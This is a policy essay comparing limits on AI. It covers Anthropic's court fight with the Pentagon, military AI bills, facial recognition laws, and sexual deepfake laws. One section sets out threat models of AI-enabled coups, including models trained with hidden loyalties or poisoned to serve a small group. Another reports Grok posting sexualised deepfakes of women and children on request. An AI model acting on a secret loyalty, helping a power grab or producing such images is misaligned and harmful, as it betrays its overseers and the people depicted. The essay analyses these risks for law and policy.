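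Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law with looser wording. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's reasons don't matter. A summary in the National Law Review warns that, under this ruling, a software firm that can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay might also count as a supply chain risk.

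Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. Her reading fits the law's purpose better, since every developer shapes what its model will do, and Congress can hardly have meant to make all of them potential threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress already had the narrower wording of section 3252 available and chose broader words.

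The courts disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the statutes can't explain why, because the First Amendment was the same in both cases. Lin relied on the officials' words, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", and on the timing of the measures, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas gave more weight to evidence that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal and that the department kept negotiating after the company's leaders published critical articles. Lin was also judging the president's order and the commercial ban, which look much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying a product does.

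The courts also looked at different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivery. Katsas was concerned about behaviour that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery, and according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". These views are compatible. The department tests each new model before approving it, but government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware. Testers can check a model's responses to thousands of sample requests and still miss a failure that would matter in a war. This is a serious worry about any supplier's model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

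Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In California, the government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal the August judgment too.

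Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Lin accepted that the department can choose its own suppliers. So even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can avoid the company's two limits by buying from someone else.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that military decisions should rest with people who are democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the military's budget or change the law, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company that makes jet engines has no say in where the air force flies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

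Letting companies set the limits could also cause practical problems. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier's lawyers whether a use counts as surveillance. If each company set its own limits, the same order might be permissible with one model and a breach of contract with another, and the companies could rewrite those limits whenever a contract came up for renewal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while reserving control over lawful uses.

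Officials can add that "all lawful uses" excludes the worst abuses because the law already forbids them. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before agencies wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the army from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The laws of war protect civilians whatever weapon an army uses.

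The main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of them twice, before development and before use in the field. Some kinds are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need, although the department's lawyers must still check that the weapon is legal.

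The directive constrains designers, but it doesn't prohibit what Anthropic refused to support. A weapon can satisfy it without a person approving each attack, because the required judgment may consist of deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. The department can also rewrite the directive. Congress has required it to report any changes and to list the autonomous weapons it approves, but not to keep the policy.

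The democratic argument is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy another model. It does not support the ban on unrelated commercial dealings, which penalised private companies that had no part in any military decision. It also depends on elected officials having considered these uses and decided to allow them. Congress had never voted on AI surveillance of Americans, so Hegseth was relying on the absence of a law as much as on any law.

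### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic claimed that a supplier may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. It did not claim a veto over military operations, and Amodei acknowledged in his public refusal that the department makes military decisions. Other firms have also refused to sell to governments for particular uses. In 2016 Pfizer stopped selling its drugs for use in lethal injections, although executions were legal in many states. Several of those states then found other drugs or methods, which suggests that one supplier's refusal has a limited effect.

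Anthropic's staff trained and tested Claude, so they know things about its reliability that few outsiders do. Their opinion that it would make dangerous errors in a weapon therefore deserves weight, even from someone who thinks a company should have no say in policy. But a military customer can run its own tests, and it might accept a higher error rate than the developer would if the alternative were losing a battle.

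The surveillance argument depends on a gap in the law. Since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out that the Defense Department buys location, browsing and social media data in bulk. EFF gives the example of someone who visits a mosque's website, follows its social media accounts and is near the building during services. Each record reveals little by itself, and an analyst would need a long time to combine them for one person, but AI could do it for millions. A promise to use Claude only lawfully might therefore still permit a great deal of surveillance.

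EFF nevertheless considers Anthropic's contract a poor way to protect privacy. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes Lin's ruling but objects to letting a few people at the military and an AI company settle such questions in private negotiations. It mainly criticizes Congress for leaving the public to depend on what companies are willing to do. This is the most persuasive position in the dispute, because Americans have no vote at Anthropic, most will never see the contract, and the company could drop its limits to win back the business.

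OpenAI's contracts show how much the limits on military AI depend on negotiation. OpenAI told the public in July that its Pentagon work also excludes mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms have the same effect as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for. If they are weaker, the public is getting less protection from similar wording. Amodei took the second view, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. OpenAI says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

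### Congress's attempts to write the limits

Two Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, introduced bills in 2026 to limit military AI by law. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two limits are close to the ones Anthropic defended, but they would apply to any model the Pentagon used, including one it had built itself. The Secretary of Defense could waive the limit on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances.

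A waiver makes such a bill easier to pass, because senators don't want to vote for a rule that might lose a war. But it also lets the official whom the limit is meant to restrain suspend that limit. If the waiver expires after 30 days and the Secretary must explain it to Congress, there is still a record of the decision. A secret, indefinite waiver would leave the department about as constrained as it is now under its own directive.

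The annual defence authorisation act was a more likely route, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 by 219 votes to 206 on July 22. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill would set up a programme to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. Incident reports could reveal that a system had misidentified people or failed in the field. But a reporting duty doesn't forbid any use, and a surveillance programme that worked as officials intended might never produce an incident to report.

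In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and says the Senate's version relies heavily on reports and on travel restrictions for officials who miss deadlines. The Senate had not begun debating its version when the House voted. A motion to start debate failed 50–46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes it needed, after Democrats objected to the size of the budget and to military action involving Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

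Congress had little time left by December 2026. The House and Senate must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and any bill not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses. Slotkin and Gillibrand would then have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in June, but it can't replace a statute because a president can withdraw a memorandum without Congress's approval. The table compares how long each kind of limit is likely to last.

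| Type of limit | What it covers | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | One supplier's models | The supplier, or the department by changing supplier |
| Department directive | The whole department | The department's leaders |
| Presidential memorandum | The agencies it names | The president or a successor |
| Statute with a waiver | Everyone the statute names | Congress, or in a particular case the official who can grant the waiver |
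| Statute without a waiver | Everyone the statute names | Congress |

Congress needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to pass or repeal a statute. This makes a statutory limit on military AI hard to remove, but also hard to enact if the president opposes it.

### Officials who no longer need anyone's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a wider argument for binding governments. To seize or keep power, a ruler needs people to carry weapons, read intercepted messages and run ministries, and those people can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would no longer need the cooperation of the people who do them now.

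An unlawful order is less likely to succeed when it needs more people's cooperation. Suppose it needs *n* people, each of whom independently refuses with probability *q*, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5% and the order needs 100 people, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If AI replaces all but five of them, the order succeeds about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, and a single refusal rarely stops an army. But the chance of success still rises steeply when fewer people have to agree.

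Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a takeover. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a loyalty that would stay hidden as the military and other agencies adopted the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could match. The remedies they propose include building military AI to obey the law, having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

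Anthropic's two limits bear directly on this danger. Mass surveillance would help a government find the people likely to resist, and autonomous weapons would reduce its need for soldiers willing to act against them. A rule that binds only companies would not cover a head of state who uses government-owned systems, even though that person is best placed to try.

The same argument counts against letting a supplier set the limits. A company's leaders control a model's training, so they could give it a secret loyalty more easily than a general could. Michael feared a version of this threat, a poisoned model, although he had no evidence that Anthropic intended to create one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the risk from AI companies as seriously as the risk from governments, so their argument supports rules for both.

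Sceptics can reply that no government has yet taken power in this way, and that a would-be dictator in the United States would also have to overcome the courts, elections and state governments. Current AI can't replace most of what an army does. A procurement statute could still help, even though someone prepared to overthrow the constitution would probably ignore it, because it would have to work years before a coup, when ordinary officials are deciding which systems to buy and whose orders those systems should follow. Most of those officials do follow the law. If they have built in human approval and independent records, a later plotter would have to remove them first, and others might notice.

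### Rivals that accept no limits

The main argument against statutory limits on the military is that China, Russia and other rivals may not adopt them. In a war, the side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to the side that doesn't. Jamming can break the radio link between a drone and its operator, and both armies in Ukraine have responded with drones that can follow a target on their own in the last part of the flight. People may also be too slow to respond to a large swarm. An American law would bind only American forces. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but it would be hard to verify, since an update could remove a human approval step from a weapon's software.

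This is a strong argument against a total ban on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against requiring human authorisation with exceptions for defending against missiles and drones, which Directive 3000.09 already treats separately. Autonomy also doesn't always help the side that has it. Commanders will keep a weapon switched off if they can't trust it near friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members.

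Military competition also gives the Pentagon a reason to tolerate suppliers with limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, while the government was defending its designation of Anthropic, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the company's newer Mythos model. Excluding a leading developer because it refused two uses also deprived American forces of its models for intelligence analysis, planning and every other use it had agreed to.

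The argument is much weaker for surveillance of Americans. Tracking people in Ohio does not help a soldier defend against a Chinese drone. Agencies looking for foreign spies inside the United States can investigate suspects under existing warrant rules without collecting everyone's movements. Congress could therefore ban AI-driven mass surveillance at home before deciding how much autonomy weapons should have, and a bill that covered only surveillance would have less need for a wartime waiver.

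## Facial recognition laws that bind only companies, only government, or both

Congress has passed no general restriction on AI surveillance of Americans, but some states and cities have restricted one form of it, facial recognition. Their laws differ in whom they bind. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 binds private parties and exempts state and local government. A 2019 San Francisco ordinance binds only city departments. Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances in 2020, one for city bureaus and one for private bodies that serve the public.

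The laws also forbid different acts and offer different remedies, so whom they bind can't alone explain their different results. Illinois's law, for example, has led to by far the largest payments, but it covers a whole state and applies to fingerprints as well as faces. The comparison is more useful for tracing how a practice continued after a law stopped some of the people doing it.

### Three definitions

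The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) defines a private entity as any individual, partnership, corporation, association "or other group, however organized", so it covers charities and individuals as well as companies. The definition excludes state and local agencies, and a separate clause exempts contractors when they work for those agencies. The legislature's findings mention finger scanners in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, but not the police.

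The San Francisco Board of Supervisors was worried about government use of face recognition. In the ordinance that added the ban to the city's *Administrative Code* (2019), the board wrote that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring.

Portland's council wanted people to have some anonymity in public spaces, according to the findings in the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*. A shop's camera can threaten that anonymity as easily as a police camera. The city's facial recognition rule for its own bureaus took effect in September 2020. Its rule for private bodies followed in January 2021 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition*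 (2021).

The table compares the current laws. The Portland column covers only the rule for private bodies, City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10*.

| | Illinois | San Francisco | Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Individuals, companies and other private groups | City officials, departments, boards and commissions | Individuals, companies and other legal entities |
| Main exemptions | State and local agencies, their contractors, many financial firms | District attorney and sheriff in some investigations, federally regulated parts of the airport and port | Federal, state and other local governments |
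| Forbidden act | Collecting a scan of someone's face without written notice and consent, or selling it | Obtaining, keeping or using face recognition on city software or devices | Using face recognition in places open to the public |
| Who may sue | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | Anyone affected, if the city fails to correct the problem within 30 days | Anyone injured by a material violation |
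| Money for the plaintiff | $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, or actual damages if higher | None, apart from legal costs | $1,000 for each day of violation, or actual damages if higher |

Portland's city bureaus may still use facial recognition to unlock staff devices and to find faces they need to blur before releasing a recording, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*. Both rules also allow automatic face detection in social media apps.

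### How legislators narrowed two of the laws

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the act each time it scans the same person. White Castle, a restaurant chain that scanned its workers' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. If a shop negligently scanned a customer's face on 30 different days, the customer could once have claimed up to $30,000 in Illinois. The customer can now claim $1,000, or the actual damage if that is greater. Portland's daily rate would allow a claim for $30,000.

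San Francisco's original ban covered any face recognition technology and any information obtained from it. In December 2019 an amendment to the *Administrative Code* (2019) limited the ban to technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". It also let departments keep devices with a built-in face recognition feature that they can't delete, as long as nobody uses the feature.

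The new wording made it less clear whether the police can ask another force to run a search. The stricter reading, that they can't, is better. The ordinance excuses the accidental receipt of such information only if the department didn't ask for it, a condition that would serve little purpose if asking were legal. The other force's software is not city-issued, which favors allowing the search, but a detective who opens the result on a city laptop is arguably accessing it on a city device.

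Voters loosened the law further in March 2024 with Proposition E. The police may now use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy on it to the supervisors. The measure also exempts police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter of the city's code, if other chapters exempt them too. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), from the San Francisco Controller's Office, notes that those drones could include facial recognition. It is unclear from the San Francisco Administrative Code whether the ban still covers them, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, but Proposition E removes drones from the chapter as a whole.

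Reporting requirements have also become lighter. Under the 2024 amendments to the *Administrative Code*, departments report on their surveillance technology every two years instead of every year, and they no longer have to report how often they shared the data with outside bodies. A July 2026 bill proposed auditing the city's use of the technology every five years instead of yearly (Bultman, 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*). Four of the 11 supervisors voted against it, according to Mission Local (2026).

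### Lawsuits against companies

The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue under the state's act without proving harm beyond the violation itself. That made it practical for lawyers to sue on behalf of everyone a company had scanned. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) puts total settlements in the billions of dollars. These are among the largest.

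| Company | Disputed practice | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suggesting names for faces in users' photos | $650 million |
| Google | Grouping photos by face | $100 million |
| TikTok | Collecting face data from videos, among other claims | $92 million |
| BNSF Railway | Scanning truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million |

BNSF settled in 2024 after a judge vacated a $228 million jury award, according to Recording Law. The jury had found 45,600 reckless violations, and the award amounted to $5,000 for each.

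Facebook's payment was less than 1% of its 2020 revenue, but in November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, the company announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited wider public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably only one of the causes.

Public officials can also obtain such sums. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company, for $1.4 billion under a biometric law that gives individuals no right to sue. But because Illinois lets individuals sue, its law can be enforced even when public officials have no interest in doing so.

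### Lawsuits against a city

San Francisco's law has been much harder to enforce. The Controller's audit found that nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. It also found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. But the city had adopted 53 policies by August 2024, and 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) calls the law a success because the public can see what surveillance technology the city uses.

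In 2020, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, arguing that the police had broken the surveillance ordinance by using a business association's cameras to watch protests after the murder of George Floyd. A judge threw the case out, and the groups lost on appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The case did not involve face recognition. Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director wrote the ordinance, sued in 2024 over alleged violations that included breaches of the face recognition ban. Its case was still under way in autumn 2025.

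In September 2025 three supervisors proposed to stop courts from making the city pay the legal fees of people who sue it successfully. Matt Dorsey, the main sponsor, said the fees encouraged baseless suits that had cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars, and accused Secure Justice of designing a law it could profit from. EFF replied that the police should answer for misusing surveillance just as they do for other misconduct, which cost the city about $70 million in settlements between 2010 and 2023.

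Dorsey's objection doesn't fit the rule well, because a plaintiff with a baseless claim loses and gets no fees. The city has to pay its own lawyers even when it wins, but repealing fee awards wouldn't change that. Repeal would mostly discourage people with good claims. The ordinance offers no damages, so without fee awards even a successful plaintiff would lose money, and the city would be less likely to face a challenge.

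### Searches by other police forces

A police force banned from running facial recognition searches can ask another force to run them. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. The police admitted to six and blamed most on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Police in Austin, Texas, had made at least 13 requests since 2020, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

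San Francisco police got help with facial recognition from the police in neighbouring Daly City and from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves forces across the region. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, as saying, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." If he is right, there are more cases than those reported. The city's public records body found that San Francisco police had broken state and local law by failing to respond properly to EFF's requests for documents about face recognition and the regional centre.

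The known searches are still very few. New York's police, who had no such ban, received 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019. New York has about ten times San Francisco's population, so San Francisco's police might have made around 1,000 requests a year if they had used the technology as freely. Even if they hid nine in ten requests, the ban probably prevented most of the searches that would otherwise have happened.

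Some police departments say that their facial recognition bans let them use results from searches run by others. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) found three interpretations. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use results that businesses gave them. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, police would accept results from other forces but not from businesses, and in Northampton they would accept them from either. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's law contained no such exceptions. Drafters can prevent this dispute by expressly forbidding officials to request or use a match, whoever runs the search.

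Federal and out-of-state agencies have also improperly gained access to San Francisco's licence plate cameras, according to an audit by the city's police reported in CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras*. California law forbids the state's police to share this data with such agencies without a warrant or court order, but a state cannot easily punish a federal agency that views it anyway. In 2026 the city cut how long the data stays on its supplier's platform from 12 months to 30 days, which protects older records from any outsider, whether or not Californian law binds that outsider.

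### Private cameras and the limits of Portland's approach

A law that binds only government also lets a private body build a facial recognition system that the police may not build themselves. New Orleans allowed its police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in serious crimes. The Washington Post (2025) revealed in May that the police had secretly relied on live facial recognition cameras run by a non-profit called Project NOLA. It had more than 200 of them and sent alerts to officers' phones when the software recognised someone on a watch list. The city's restrictions applied to the officers but not to Project NOLA, which could keep scanning faces even if every officer turned the alerts off.

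Portland's two ordinances come closest to stopping this. Their definition of a private entity has no exception for non-profits, and the rule for city bureaus covers the police. A charity couldn't run the cameras in a Portland shop, whether or not it sent alerts to the police.

The law is less clear on whether the charity could point the same cameras at the street. The private ban applies in places that offer goods, services or amusements to the public, which may not include a pavement, and it excludes private homes and clubs. A homeowner could probably scan passers-by from a window and offer the results to the police, although the rule for bureaus should stop Portland's officers from using the software themselves.

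The larger gap is that Portland's rules don't cover other governments. The private-sector rule expressly excludes federal and state bodies, counties and other cities, and the rule for bureaus covers only Portland's own. The county sheriff and federal agents can therefore use face recognition within the city limits. Portland could not have bound federal agencies, and a state law would be a much better way to bind the sheriff.

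### How a law on companies restrained the police

Clearview AI's dispute with the British regulator was partly about its police customers. In Illinois, the law prohibited collecting a face scan without consent, and Clearview had to collect faces before it could sell searches to anyone. The ACLU and five other groups sued the company in May 2020. Clearview argued, among other defences, that it fell under the law's exemption for government contractors. A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the two sides settled before a court ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law.

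The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* treats different kinds of customer differently.

| Customer | Limit on access to Clearview's database |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals across the country | Permanent ban, with exceptions that follow the Illinois act |
| Private companies in Illinois | Five-year ban without those exceptions |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including the police | Five-year ban |
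| Agencies of other states | None |
| Federal agencies, even in Illinois | None |

The Illinois legislature had exempted the police from the act, but the police still lost access to Clearview for five years because the act bound their supplier. Unlike the supplier in the previous section, which chose to limit military uses of its model, Clearview wanted to sell and stopped because a statute let people sue it. In May 2020, before the settlement, Clearview was facing several lawsuits and told a federal court that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts and all accounts in Illinois.

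The restraint on government was nevertheless narrow. Illinois police could still run other software on their own mugshots. A federal agency in Chicago could keep using Clearview, and the settlement doesn't forbid it to pass a match to the local police. Business Insider reported that more than 200 private organisations across the country had used Clearview, and Gizmodo put its publicly funded American clients at about 2,000. If those figures are right, the permanent ban covered about a tenth of the company's customers. The settlement did end Clearview's practice of giving free trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge.

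The ban on private customers may have strengthened Clearview's legal position, because a company that sells only to government can more plausibly claim the contractor exemption. Under the settlement, Clearview had to delete the face data it held from when it served private customers, but it could recreate the data while working under an exemption. The plaintiffs acknowledged that it would do so or already had. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces from its results, but they must send the company a photograph to do so.

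Clearview's finances also limited what the act could do. If the company had unlawfully scanned a million people in Illinois, the minimum damages would have been $1 billion. In a separate group of lawsuits, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth only about $225 million. Clearview couldn't have paid damages on that scale, so its victims became part-owners, who will receive more if it sells more searches. The court order against selling to private customers was the more useful remedy because it didn't depend on Clearview's wealth.

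A judge signed the ACLU settlement on May 11, 2022, according to the ACLU, so the five-year ban on sales to Illinois police ends on May 11, 2027. The plaintiffs promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices as long as the company complies with the settlement. Once the ban expires, they can ask the court to release them from that promise, but only if a new law restricts such sales. To keep Illinois police from using Clearview after the ban, legislators would therefore have to bind the police directly or remove the exemption for their contractors.

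## Sexual deepfakes: rules that bind individual users

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or having sex, are the clearest AI harm done mostly by private individuals. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake nude picture needs only one photograph and a phone. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* puts non-consensual pornography at up to 95% of the deepfakes online, and women at 99% of its targets. A rule that bound only companies would not cover the individuals who make these deepfakes.

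### How the tools became cheap

Deepfakes began to spread in 2017. Making one then took many pictures of the target, a good graphics card and some skill. In 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Anyone could now train it further on pictures of one person and share the result as a small file. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 public model variants built to imitate particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer.

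"Nudification" apps are even easier to use, because they need only one clothed photograph and no training. James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the American law on sexual deepfakes, had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. If one company had closed his account, he could have switched to another within minutes.

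### Three laws with different targets

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime for "any person" to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, whether real or forged. President Trump signed it on May 19, and the criminal part took effect immediately. If the image is a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable and did not consent to publication. They must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image depicts, that the content isn't a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or was meant to. If the victim is a minor, consent is irrelevant, but the publisher must have intended to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

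Even this law exempts lawful investigations and intelligence work by American government agencies. It also doesn't cover a person who makes a forgery and keeps it private.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Congress expressly extended the commission's power here to non-profits, so the FTC can act against a charity that runs a forum.

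British law goes further against individuals. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Creating one without consent became an offence on February 6, 2026, with a potentially unlimited fine, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. Asking someone else to create one is also an offence.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then added rules on the tools. It received royal assent on April 29 and was due to take effect on June 29, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), although the UK Parliament's official text, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), includes provisions that are not yet in force. A UK government factsheet lists a new offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool, but it does not list possessing one. The rule is stricter for models optimised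 to produce child abuse images, which are illegal even to possess. The act also gives platforms a 48-hour limit and provides for a registry that helps them recognise known images when someone uploads them again.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse images. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. A supplier breaks it if the system is meant to produce such material. A supplier also breaks it if producing such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures can include filtering training data, training the model to refuse and checking users' prompts, according to the regulation's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

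The ban also forbids use, but only by a "deployer", a term that excludes people acting for purely personal reasons. A separate EU directive requires member states to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

| | United States | England and Wales | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an image | Crime | Crime | Left to national criminal law |
| Making an image and keeping it | Not covered if the victim is an adult | Crime if the victim is an adult or a child | Banned, except for purely personal use |
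| Supplying a tool | Not covered | Crime under the 2026 act | Banned if the tool is made for this or lacks safeguards |
| Hosting an image | Removal within 48 hours | Removal within 48 hours | Left to the Digital Services Act |

The American column covers only the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Other federal laws already punish making sexual images of real children.

### What Grok's users did

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, it gained a feature that let users edit photographs. Users soon found they could reply to a woman's picture with a short instruction to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

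That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. About 65% of the sample was sexualised in some way, which implies 3 million images in total. But the group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear, so many of the 3 million didn't show nudity.

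The EU ban and the American act both cover only images more revealing than a bikini. The Independent's *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* describes users putting women in transparent bikinis or revealing clothes. A fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini would humiliate her but probably fall outside both laws. British law is broader because its definition of an intimate image includes a person in underwear or transparent clothing.

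X first blamed its users, announcing in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 14 it promised to stop users from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothes, but only in places where this was illegal.

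### Action against the company and its users

By then several governments had intervened. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* notes that a court could also block X in the UK. French police searched X's Paris offices in February.

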